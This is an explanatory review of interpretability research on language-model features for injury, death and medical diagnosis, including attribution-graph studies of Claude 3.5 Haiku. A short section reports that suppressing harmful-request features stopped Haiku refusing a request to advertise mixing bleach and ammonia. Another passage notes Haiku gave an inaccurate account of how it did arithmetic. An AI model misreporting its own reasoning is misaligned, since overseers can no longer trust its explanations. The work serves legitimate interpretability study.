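In Gemma-2-2B, feature 3247 on Neuronpedia mixes anatomy with injury, as does feature 1794 one layer earlier. For feature 3417, one layer after 3247, the top output words that Neuronpedia lists are nearly all about wounds and injuries. Each layer has its own dictionary, so these may be different features that share a subject rather than evidence that the model separates injuries from anatomy across layers. McDougall and colleagues list matching features between neighbouring layers as an open problem.

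All ten of feature 5783's top output words on Neuronpedia are forms of "injure" or "injury", with scores above 2, so its direction is closely connected to that word family. But its density is nearly one token in a hundred, or about 29,400 tokens in the sample. Such words are far rarer than that in ordinary text, so the feature must also fire on many other tokens. Some of these could come from descriptions of injuries that use other words, and others could be unrelated to injury.

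Features in wider dictionaries can be much rarer. Feature 5984 comes from a dictionary of 131,072 features, eight times as many as the one that contains 12541. It raises the logits for forms of "wound" and the Spanish "herida", and according to Neuronpedia it fires on 0.005% of tokens, which would be about 160 in the sample. Feature splitting would produce this pattern, but the wider dictionary belongs to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, so size isn't the only difference between the two dictionaries.

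In Gemma 3 27B, the clearest output words come from late in the model. For feature 8905 in layer 53, about 85% of the way through, Neuronpedia gives "body" a score of 4.66, while the lowest words on the list reach a magnitude of only 0.35. The top ten also includes "Körper" in German, "cuerpo" in Spanish and "बॉडी", the English word written in Hindi script. The label, "body parts and substances", doesn't fit these words well because they name the whole body, not parts of it. Emails and program functions also have a "body", and both are common in chatbot conversations, which make up the sample for this feature, so the feature needs testing on text such as "the body of the email".

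Output words are hard to use as evidence at layer 16, which is only about a quarter of the way through the model. For feature 46260, "bruise injuries", Neuronpedia lists "bruises" first and "bruising" eighth, with stray letters in several scripts between them. The stray letters are weak evidence against the label because many layers follow. The output words match the label even less well for feature 8542, "wound, vulnerability, worn". They include a semicolon, a curly bracket and the French word for "leaders". Going by the label alone, "wound" could also be the past tense of "wind", as in winding a clock.

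A medical label can be wrong about the kind of thing a feature represents. On Neuronpedia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labels feature 27160 in layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B as medical terms for body parts, while o4-mini labels it as long technical words of any kind. Testing the feature on "femur", a short word for a body part, and "photosynthesis", a long word from outside medicine, would distinguish between the two. The feature's top output words are mostly single letters, which don't help decide between the labels.

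### Animals, accidents and assaults

Gemma 2 has features that seem to separate human bodies from animal ones, but they may differ in which body-part words they promote rather than in whose body it is. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 12821 makes the model more likely to output "tail", "horns", "wings", "paws" and "hooves", and two of its three labels on Neuronpedia are about animal body parts. Apart from one scrap of code, its top output words all name parts that people don't have. Feature 8146 has the human label, but its output words fit a horse's shoulder as well as a person's. The phrases "the horse's shoulder" and "the angel's wings" would test whether the features depend on the owner or the part, because each combines one kind of owner with a part more typical of the other.

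The better evidence comes from a feature related to illness, feature 9074 in layer 23, which is labelled as being about veterinary practice. It makes several words more likely, including "veterinarians", "owners", "soundness" (which vets use of horses that walk normally), the start of "lameness" and a Chinese character for "lame". According to Neuronpedia, the words it makes least likely include "Women", "child" and words for women or children in French, Swedish, Romanian and Turkish. There is no reason for a general medical feature to make these words less likely. The list also contains some unrelated words, but the pattern suggests that this feature separates animal patients from human ones.

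A search for injury features that distinguish accidents from assaults found none. The closest was feature 33325 in layer 34 of Gemma-2-27B, which two of its three labels connect with gunshot wounds. Neuronpedia lists "wounds", "gunshot" and "bullet" among its top output words, so it seems to combine an injury with a cause. But gunshot wounds can be accidental, so this combination does not separate accidents from assaults. According to the third label, from o4-mini, the feature fires on numbers. Reports of shootings contain many numbers, such as calibres and counts of shots, but given the output words, that label is probably incomplete.

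The search did find features for events that can injure people. The top output words on Neuronpedia for feature 12391 in Gemma-2-2B, which is about vehicle collisions, include six forms of "collision" or "collide" and a character used in Japanese for running someone over, but no words for injuries. Neuronpedia also shows that feature 55774 in the wider dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT mostly promotes forms of "assault". A feature for violent crime on Neuronpedia promotes "victim", "investigation" and "suspect".

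Gemma may therefore distinguish the two kinds of injury by combining features. The collision and injury features could both be active in "a van hit her and broke her collarbone", and the assault and injury features in "he attacked her and broke her collarbone". A dictionary wouldn't need a separate feature for each combination. The failed search is only weak evidence that no such feature exists, since it relied on labels and Gemma Scope has tens of millions of features.

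### Labels taken from the strongest examples

Most of these labels describe strong activations. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* called the site's early automatic labels "not currently amazing". The labelling models have improved since then, but Neuronpedia's guide still describes making labels from a feature's top activations. A labelling model given the 20 strongest examples of feature 5783 would have seen fewer than one in a thousand of the tokens on which the feature probably fired.

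*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay about the Claude 3 Sonnet features, objects to naming features this way and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". By Anthropic's scores, a typical text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, by the essay's estimate from one of Anthropic's graphs.

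Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had answered this kind of objection in 2023 by arguing that strong activations change the model's predictions more, so interpreting them correctly matters most. The decoder's design supports this, because it multiplies a feature's direction by its strength. A commenter on the essay agreed that strength matters and suggested weighting each activation by it. Suppose an injury feature fires on 100 tokens. Ten are about real injuries, with a strength of 20, and the other 90 are about something else, with a strength of 1. By simple count, the label is right 10% of the time. Weighted by strength, it is right for 200 out of 290 units of activation, or 69%. The commenter also accepted that weak activations have some effect, since removing them makes the model's predictions worse, though by less than removing strong ones.

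Newer labelling methods deal with part of the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one in which the labelling model receives up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activations, from weakest to strongest. The test of each label includes some deliberately difficult texts, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For 12541, such a text might be about stretching a healthy shoulder. Random texts make an easier test, because even a label as vague as "medicine" would separate injury reports from recipes and computer code.

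*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that details of the testing procedure account for most of the variation in label scores. When McDougall and colleagues scored their own labels, rarer features tended to score higher, which would favour a narrow feature for wounds over a broad one for injuries. This trend doesn't show that any particular label is accurate, and Neuronpedia lists no scores for features 8905 or 8542.

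A more direct test of a label is to write new texts that fit it and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions, and the new texts didn't activate it at all. Another feature was labelled as third-person singular verbs but activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were chosen to show the advantages of a new labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such failures are. Anyone can run the same check on an injury feature by writing a few sentences about sprains, burns and fractures and entering them on Neuronpedia.

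Weak activations matter more for some uses than for others. Steering usually involves high strengths, where a label based on strong examples is most likely to fit. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an injury feature fired would be wrong 90 times out of 100 in the example above. Raising the alarm threshold to 10 would remove all those errors, but the monitor could then miss a user's passing mention of a swollen wrist.

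## Death and dying as features

Injury features such as 12541 in Gemma-2-9B can fire on text in which everyone survives. The open catalogs also have features for death itself, with different kinds responding to different aspects of it. The table gives an example of each kind from Neuronpedia. GPT-2 Small is a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| What it seems to follow | Model, layer and feature | Labels, shortened | Some top output words | Density |
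|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying | Gemma-2-9B-IT, 31, 15624 | death and dying; causes and consequences of death | death, muerte, died | 0.627% |
| Killing | GPT-2 Small, 4, 3432 | death or killing; people being killed | spree, slain, rampage | 0.031% |
| Counts of the dead | Gemma-2-2B, 20, 1651 | casualties from attacks; deaths and fatalities | deaths, fatalities, mortality | 0.350% |
| Mourning | GPT-2 Small, 5 | grief or mourning; mourning and loss | mourn, sorrow, widow | 0.027% |
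| Obituaries | Gemma-2-2B, 16, 8758 | obituaries; numbers, dates or symbols | peacefully, Hospice, surrounded | 0.032% |

Features about death differ from dead features, which never fire. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used identical SAE settings on two models and found that almost no features were dead in GPT-2, but over 70% were dead in AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure.

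Feature 15624 fires on about one token in 160, according to Neuronpedia. Like injury feature 5783, it fires too often to be responding only to the words it promotes, and it may stay active throughout accounts of how someone died. Gemma 2 models have related features in much earlier layers. In layer 7 of the 2B model, feature 5286 promotes "dies", "dying" and the French "mourir", according to Neuronpedia. It also promotes "Die", which is both an English verb and a German word for "the". If it fired on "Die Katze schläft" ("the cat is sleeping"), it would be responding at least partly to spelling.

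Two of the three labels for feature 1651 on Neuronpedia mention attacks, conflict or civilians, but "mortality" is more typical of public health than of war. Testing the feature on a sentence about infant mortality would show whether those labels are too narrow. According to Neuronpedia, a similar feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "casualties", "victims", "losses" and 死者 ("the dead" in Japanese and Chinese). It is unclear whether either feature fires on a single death or only on multiple deaths. Comparing activations on "forty people drowned" and "her uncle drowned" would be a simple test.

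Feature 8758, the obituary feature, is the best candidate for a feature that responds to a type of document. Its output words include "peacefully" and "surrounded", which are not specific to death but are common in death notices, as in "died peacefully, surrounded by family". The scores are weak, with "peacefully" at 0.59 and a piece of programming code at 0.50. The labels on Neuronpedia differ on whether the feature concerns obituaries or dates, and both could be right, since death notices are full of dates. A notice that gives a woman's dates and surviving children without any word for death would test whether the form alone activates the feature. Feature 23667, from a wider dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT, has clearer output words on Neuronpedia: "obituary" (1.50), "tributes", "eulogy" and "memorial".

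### Mourning doves and dead batteries

The mourning feature's page on Neuronpedia shows texts on which it fires, including some in which nobody has died:

| Text, shortened | Token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| a bird "too light-colored for a mourning dove" | mourning | 33.9 |
| women in Gaza mourning two people killed | mourning | 33.0 |
| grief over losing a parent | grief | 26.5 |
| "Good grief" | grief | 17.8 |
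| a bereaved father | bere | 12.6 |
| a department store "bereft of benefactors" | bere | 12.5 |

The strongest example is "mourning" in "mourning dove". The model has not yet processed "dove" at that point, so the bird's name doesn't prove that the feature responds to the word rather than to grief. Similarly, "bere" could begin either "bereaved" or "bereft". But the preceding text, "too light-colored for a", doesn't suggest grief, so the word "mourning" itself probably accounts for most of the activation.

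"Good grief" is more informative because "Good" comes before "grief". It has the weakest activation of the seven examples with the token "grief", which suggests that the feature takes some account of meaning. But the feature also fires at 20.5 on the start of "Mourre" in a French painting's title, despite the French words before it. That is about as strong as its activation on the start of "Mourning" in "National Day of Mourning".

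For the same reason, "dead battery" is a poor test of a death feature. A better pair is "the battery was dead" and "the horse was dead", where the model already knows the subject when it reaches "dead". A good feature to try is 1290 in layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B, which Neuronpedia labels as the word "dead" and the idea of being "dead or inoperative". Its top output words include Russian, Turkish and Spanish words for "dead", as well as "lifeless", but none that means flat or broken. The possible results would mean different things:

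- If it fired equally on both sentences, it could be following the word or a broad idea of no longer working. "The battery had run flat" would help separate these, because it keeps the idea without the word.
- If it fired only on the horse, the model would have separated biological death from the figurative sense by layer 33. "The horse had stopped breathing" would then show whether the feature needs the word "dead" at all.
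- If it fired on both but more weakly on the battery, the feature would be mixed, as the mourning feature seems to be.

The layer strongly affects what a "kill" feature can detect. Feature 23641 in GPT-2 Small is taken from the residual stream before the first layer, when the stream contains only the token and its position, so it can't distinguish killing a hostage from killing a computer process. One of its Neuronpedia labels, "the word 'Kill' in various contexts", is accurate, but the other, "acts of killing or violence", describes more than the feature could detect. Feature 10791 in the earliest Gemma-2-9B dictionary, taken after one layer, still seems closely tied to spelling. Neuronpedia labels it as killing or murder, but its top output token is "Kil", as in Kilmarnock.

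The output words Neuronpedia lists for feature 3432 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small are mostly about violence against people, such as "slain" and "bystanders", but they also include "switch", as in "killswitch". Gemma-2-2B may have a separate feature for the computing sense of "kill". Neuronpedia labels feature 9402 in layer 9 as commands for ending processes and handling errors. Its output words are unrelated scraps of code and names, which don't support the label but are only weak evidence against it so early in the model. If "the process was killed" activated 9402 but no feature for violent killing, the model would have separated the two senses. If it activated both, the model might have one feature for the word and another for its meaning, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with "alone".

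In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features in GPT-2 Small separate the different meanings of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that shared a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings, and checked whether the strongest feature on the word was the same in both sentences. Different meanings were more likely to have different strongest features from about layer 6 onward. This measure can mislead on its own, because an SAE whose features fired at random would score almost perfectly. Still, the result is a reason to expect features in earlier layers, such as those for killing and mourning, to mix senses. One exception is a layer 5 feature on Neuronpedia for the rock band the Grateful Dead, where the word "Grateful" comes before "Dead" and helps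 identify its meaning.

Features can also distinguish between kinds of death. *pSAE-chiatry* (2024) reports that a suicide-related feature in Gemma-2-2B responded more strongly to prompts about suicide than to prompts about homicide. A general death feature should respond to both, so this comparison is better evidence that the feature is specific to suicide than a comparison with harmless prompts would be. Artificially increasing the feature's activation also changed the model's output.

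### A model that reads hospital codes

Some features predict the words that usually surround a reported death. According to Neuronpedia, a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small promotes "illness", "gunshot", "pneumonia" and "overdose", all of which can complete "he died of". Neuronpedia also lists a feature in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that promotes "certificate", "toll" and "sentence", which follow the word "death". In both cases the writer has usually already mentioned the death, whereas a hospital record gives measurements and treatments before the outcome.

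In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) describe a small model with 14.5 million parameters that reads coded medical records instead of prose. Each laboratory result, drug, vital sign or diagnosis becomes one token. For example, LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5 is a troponin result in the highest fifth of values. They trained separate copies on INSPECT (19,000 outpatients) and MIMIC-IV (425,000 intensive-care admissions). The model learns to predict the next token, which can be death, and the time until that event.

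In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), the same researchers trained dictionaries of 3,072 features at ten points in the model, with 16 features active at each token. On INSPECT, 45.7% of the features at the input each fired on only one code. By layer 6, only 0.5% did, and the average feature fired on 29.9 codes.

The input figure is unsurprising because, as with GPT-2's "Kill" feature, only the token itself is available at that point, and 3,072 features are more than enough for a vocabulary of 220 codes. The layer 6 figure shows that features combine codes, but 30 codes out of 220 could be either a clinical concept or a loose mixture. At that layer, 92.2% of features had more than half of their activations in one category, such as laboratory tests or drugs. These categories are very broad, since sodium and troponin tests both count as laboratory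 tests.

Feature 2187, from layer 6 of the MIMIC-IV model, is easier to interpret. It fires most on very high troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and also on high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. When Sainsbury and colleagues tested each feature separately, this one was the strongest predictor of death. Labeling it "death" would be misleading, because the codes it fires on describe a seriously ill patient who may recover.

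### Predicting who died

To predict deaths using all the features together, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged the strength of each layer 6 feature over a patient's record. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and combines them into a risk score. For comparison, they did the same with the model's raw activations and with simple counts of codes. On a third dataset, eICU-CRD, which covers 208 hospitals, they ran the MIMIC-IV model without retraining it but trained new SAEs on its activations.

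The table shows each method's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset and part of the record used | SAE features | Raw activations | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU-CRD, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, one year, to predict death within three | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
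| eICU-CRD, full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV, full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

SAE features appear to predict death in intensive care almost perfectly when they use full records, but those records include events near the end, such as orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment, which can reveal the outcome. Sainsbury and colleagues excluded the death code from the code counts, but they don't report excluding it from the feature averages. If it stayed in, a feature that detected only that code could also identify the patients who died.

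SAE features lose their advantage in the shorter windows, which are a fairer test. They do slightly worse than raw activations on eICU-CRD, where the confidence intervals overlap, and clearly worse on MIMIC-IV. They also do worse than counting codes on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, although the INSPECT comparison includes only 41 deaths. The SAE seems to discard information that helps predict death. It may keep the largest activations and lose small differences in how ill patients are. That would also fit the length-of-stay results, where SAE features did worse than raw activations on every dataset.

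A feature that predicts death well may not represent a cause of it. The drugs and tests ordered in a patient's record reflect doctors' judgements about how ill the patient is, and the model can learn from those judgements without learning what the treatments do. When Sainsbury and colleagues added insulin to patients' records, FlatASCEND predicted higher blood glucose, although insulin lowers it, probably because doctors give insulin to people whose glucose is already high. The researchers switched off features in one set of experiments, but these concerned the blood thinner warfarin rather than death, and no effect fell clearly outside the range for random features.

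The hospital study has an advantage over the text catalogs because its features can be checked against recorded outcomes. A feature that fires on "the captain died at dawn" correctly identifies a death in the text even if the captain is fictional. Feature 2187 has no sentence like this to compare it with, but researchers can count how many of the patients on whom it fires later die. Most of those patients may still survive. About 2.6% of MIMIC-IV admissions ended in death, so even if patients with a certain feature died five times as often as average, 87% of them would survive.

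A feature that responds to text mentioning death may not respond to signs that a patient is dying, or vice versa. Feature 15624, for example, might fire on every obituary but not on a clinical note describing rising troponin, falling blood pressure and failing kidneys. Entering such a note on Neuronpedia, with the outcome left out, would test this.

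## A diagnosis the prompt never names

One way to test whether a model has inferred a diagnosis is to describe a patient's symptoms without naming the disease. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Features for the unnamed disease became active, and suppressing them changed the model's answer. This is the best published example of medical features affecting a language model's answers.

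### Tracing one feature to the next

An SAE can show that features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and a disease are all active, but not whether the first two activated the third. To trace such links, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes the activations that enter a layer's MLP, the block that contains the layer's neurons, and predicts what the MLP will add to the residual stream. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones:

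a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) lists the strengths of that layer's features. JumpReLU is the threshold rule from Gemma Scope. D(k→ℓ) holds the directions that features in layer k add to the output of layer ℓ. Training brings each ŷ(ℓ) close to the MLP's real output and penalises active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

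An attribution graph uses these features to map how the model reached one output token on one prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. The link from feature s to a later feature t has the value

aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t on that prompt. The links into a feature add up to its strength before the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pregnancy feature is active at 4 with a weight of 0.5, a blood pressure feature at 3 with a weight of 0.4, and a headache feature at 2 with a weight of 0.1. A disease feature that receives all three gets 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 3.4. If its threshold is 2, it fires. Without the pregnancy feature it would get only 1.4 and stay off.

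The graph leaves some of the computation unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt, they add error nodes that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, but these nodes have no interpretation. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information about a pregnancy reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

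Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes but loses 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

### From symptoms to preeclampsia

The main medical prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are mildly raised. Haiku had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure and can cause serious complications.

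Lindsey and colleagues found these steps in the graph:

1. The prompt activates features for pregnancy, pain in the upper right abdomen, headache, high blood pressure and liver problems.
2. Those features activate preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes by far the most, followed by blood pressure.
3. Features for a rival explanation, diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts (biliary disorders), become active as well.
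4. The preeclampsia features activate features for other signs of the disease, including visual problems and protein in the urine, and these raise the probability of the two top answers.

Some features in the preeclampsia group fire most strongly on the word "preeclampsia", some on discussions of its symptoms, and others throughout any text about the condition. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that "the" preeclampsia feature is therefore shorthand for several representations with slightly different contents. The features that fire most on the word itself are the most informative here, because the word doesn't appear in the prompt. A feature for the symptoms could be active simply because the prompt lists some of them.

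The grouping is also a matter of judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, criticise all earlier work of this kind for relying on ad hoc human interpretation of the features, and automate the whole process. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features from their descriptions. On 100 prompts about capital cities that required an intermediate step, the model produced a group for that step in 97. This suggests that researchers who group features by hand aren't just inventing the groups, at least where the intermediate step is as clear as Texas is between Dallas and Austin. Grouping features for several competing diagnoses would be a harder test.

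### What happens without the preeclampsia features

Haiku could have reached the same answer without a diagnosis. Medical texts often mention visual disturbances near phrases such as "weeks gestation" and "right upper quadrant pain", so the model could have learned a direct association. Queloz and Beckmann explain that a direct association would appear in the graph as links straight from the prompt's words to the answer, whereas the main links here pass through preeclampsia. But the two routes can coexist. When Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, some links pass through Texas and others go directly from Dallas to Austin.

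Lindsey and colleagues tested the role of the preeclampsia features by setting them to −2 times their original strength. Of the five groups of features for further signs of preeclampsia, four fell to zero and the other fell to 37% of its original strength. The biliary features apparently stayed almost unchanged, at 98%. Haiku's question was now about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease, and the likely diagnosis in its explanation was gallbladder disease.

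This is much stronger evidence than a label, since a feature may respond to a few associated words rather than to the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that seemed to represent reasoning and inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features fired, depending on the model and data. In the preeclampsia case, the researchers had finished labeling and grouping the features before the intervention, and had predicted from the graph that the answer depended on those features. If the intervention had merely damaged the model, Haiku might have produced nonsense or a vague question, but it produced a sensible question about the other disease whose features were active.

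The change in the answer is better evidence than the fall in the symptom features. Some of that fall may be automatic, because the intervention method guarantees that direct effects match the graph for features up to a chosen layer. Setting the features to zero would also be a useful test, since the strength of −2 is outside the normal range. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount would show how easily the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues report neither test for this prompt.

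The intervention also doesn't show whether the preeclampsia features respond to a combination of findings or to a few words that often appear in articles about the disease. Changing the blood pressure from 162/98 to 112/70 would remove one of the main signs but keep the vocabulary. If the features stayed just as active, they would be responding more to the words than to the patient's condition.

### Three more patients

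Lindsey and colleagues give attribution graphs for three other patients. None of the prompts names the conditions in the middle column.

| Patient | Conditions with active features | Haiku asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman, 32, with abdominal pain and high blood pressure | preeclampsia, biliary disorders | visual disturbances |
| Woman, 35, with a severe headache that began at the gym | bleeding around the brain, meningitis | neck stiffness |
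| Woman, 24, with a headache, fever, confusion and a stiff neck | meningitis | rash |
| Man, 45, with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles | heart failure, acute coronary syndrome | chest pain |

The result is simplest for the meningitis patient, where features for a stiff neck activate meningitis features, which make "rash" more likely. Meningitis features are also active for the woman with the gym headache, even though meningitis is not a particularly likely diagnosis. They receive input from the features for bleeding around the brain, perhaps because both conditions can cause a stiff neck. This looks more like an association between related diseases than a judgement about this patient.

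The heart-failure case is the least clear. Features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath activate heart-failure features, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also make "chest pain" more likely, but they receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Asking about chest pain is a good choice because it helps distinguish the two conditions. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Haiku's answer reflected that difference or knowledge that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening.

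Haiku's written explanation mentions a "potentially life-threatening cardiac condition", but it is poor evidence of how the model chose the question. Elsewhere in the paper, Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but the graph for that sum showed one set of features estimating the size of the total and another working out its last digit. The explanation about heart disease might be accurate, but the graph for the diagnosis doesn't confirm it, because a feature for a dangerous disease can affect an answer without any representation of the danger.

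The medical evidence from Haiku therefore consists of four prompts, with an intervention on only one. Lindsey and colleagues describe the preeclampsia result as "a single, brief case study" with textbook symptoms. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a graph like this can justify trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. The results show that a model can use an unnamed disease as an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

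### Bleach and ammonia

When someone asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, Haiku also has to supply a fact missing from the prompt, which is that mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Nothing in the request sounds threatening, and the model will write an advertisement for each product separately, but it refuses to advertise the combination.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I". Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia activate features for the dangers of mixing the two. These activate features for harmful requests, which activate features for refusing. Another group, for warning the user, receives input from the danger features, but features for refusing and for the model's role as an assistant normally hold it back. The researchers suppressed three parts of this network in turn:

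| Suppressed features | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | something closer to a public safety announcement |
| The conversation between a human and an assistant | an immediate warning |

The second result is the most useful for understanding harm to the body. With the harmful-request features suppressed, Haiku no longer refused outright but still used the information that the mixture was dangerous. This suggests that one group of features represents a harmful request and the other a physical danger, a difference that a catalog would hide if it labelled both "harm". Claude 3 Sonnet's general harm feature, which fired on credit card theft as well as violence, seems closer to the harmful-request group.

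How much Haiku inferred about the body is less certain. The summary of the graph has no separate step for toxic gas or injured lungs, and the danger of this mixture is widely known, so the model may have learned to associate the two products directly with a warning. A less well-known combination would be a better test, because the model would have to work out the danger from what each substance does.

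The same paper offers a hypothesis about how features for particular harms come to cause refusals. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, it may form separate features for many kinds of harm. Fine-tuning, the later training that makes it an assistant, may then connect these to general features for harmful requests. Several findings fit this hypothesis. Features for particular harms fire mostly on ordinary text, while harmful-request features fire mostly in conversations with an assistant. The features that generally feed into a harmful-request feature include ones for assassination, criminals and blackmail.

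Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text also had very few refusal features. This is weaker support, because that text contains few refusals, so a dictionary could miss refusal features even if the model had them. Comparing the connections in one model before and after fine-tuning would test the hypothesis more directly. If the hypothesis is correct, an injury feature could exist long before the model learned to respond to an injury with caution.

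### Medical concepts in other models

Later studies cover many more cases, but most look for medical information without tracing it from symptom to diagnosis to answer. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) maps the layers of five open models that seem to process ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama 3.3 70B, it places symptoms in layers 0–9 and 15–40, and diseases in layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37. A map of whole layers is too coarse to show whether a symptom activates the model's representation of a particular disease.

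Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on models that match medical questions to documents. A feature for kidney stones had a strength of 0.502 on a question about "kidney stones" and 0.486 on a passage that used the medical term "urolithiasis". The passage also mentioned "stone episodes", so the feature may have been responding partly to a shared word.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of medical SAE features in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They searched 11 open Qwen and Gemma models for features that distinguished 17 broad groups of diseases, such as circulatory and respiratory disease, in 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. The best single features reached an AUC of 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models. They then counted how many of the ten best features for each group fired on other texts.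 In the Qwen models, an average of only 2.0–2.7 of the ten fired on the bare name of a diagnosis, and 0.3–0.6 on summaries from a neighbouring disease group.

These features seem to need more than a disease name to fire. Part of the difference could come from length, since a full summary gives a feature many more chances to fire than a three-word diagnosis. But summaries from neighbouring groups are also long, and few of the features fired on them. The comparison differs from the preeclampsia case because a discharge summary usually names the patient's disease. A closer match would require removing the diagnosis from the summaries and leaving the symptoms.

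Vaidyanathan and colleagues also steered the models, using directions that each combined many features for one disease group. Adding the direction for the correct group raised the probability of the correct multiple-choice answer in all 11 models, by 0.1 to 7.8 percentage points, but in two of the six Gemma models, random directions did at least as well. When three models wrote diagnoses in their own words, steering gave 1.1 to 2.3 more correct answers per hundred cases, and steering towards the wrong group made the results worse. This is causal evidence from far more patients than the Haiku study, but the effects are small and the categories are much broader than a single disease.

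Other researchers have studied urgency, which Lindsey and colleagues could not identify in the heart-failure graph. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave 60 patient descriptions to two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B. The cases ranged from patients who needed monitoring at home to those who needed emergency care. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, on the SAE features active on each description. It separated emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95–1.00. A model's features can therefore contain information about whether a patient needs emergency care, but this doesn't show that Haiku used such information when it asked about chest pain.

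The medical features that Fraile Navarro and colleagues selected fired on the patient's story but were inactive at the token where the model chose a multiple-choice answer, so their direct contribution to the choice was zero. The model may still have used them, because attention heads could have carried information from the story to that token in another form. An attribution graph could show such indirect routes, but the researchers measured only direct effects on the answer letters.

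Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, give a clearer example of information that a model fails to use. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose or a heart emergency. A probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. Some of the probe's success may come from writing style, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would have an AUC of about 0.83.

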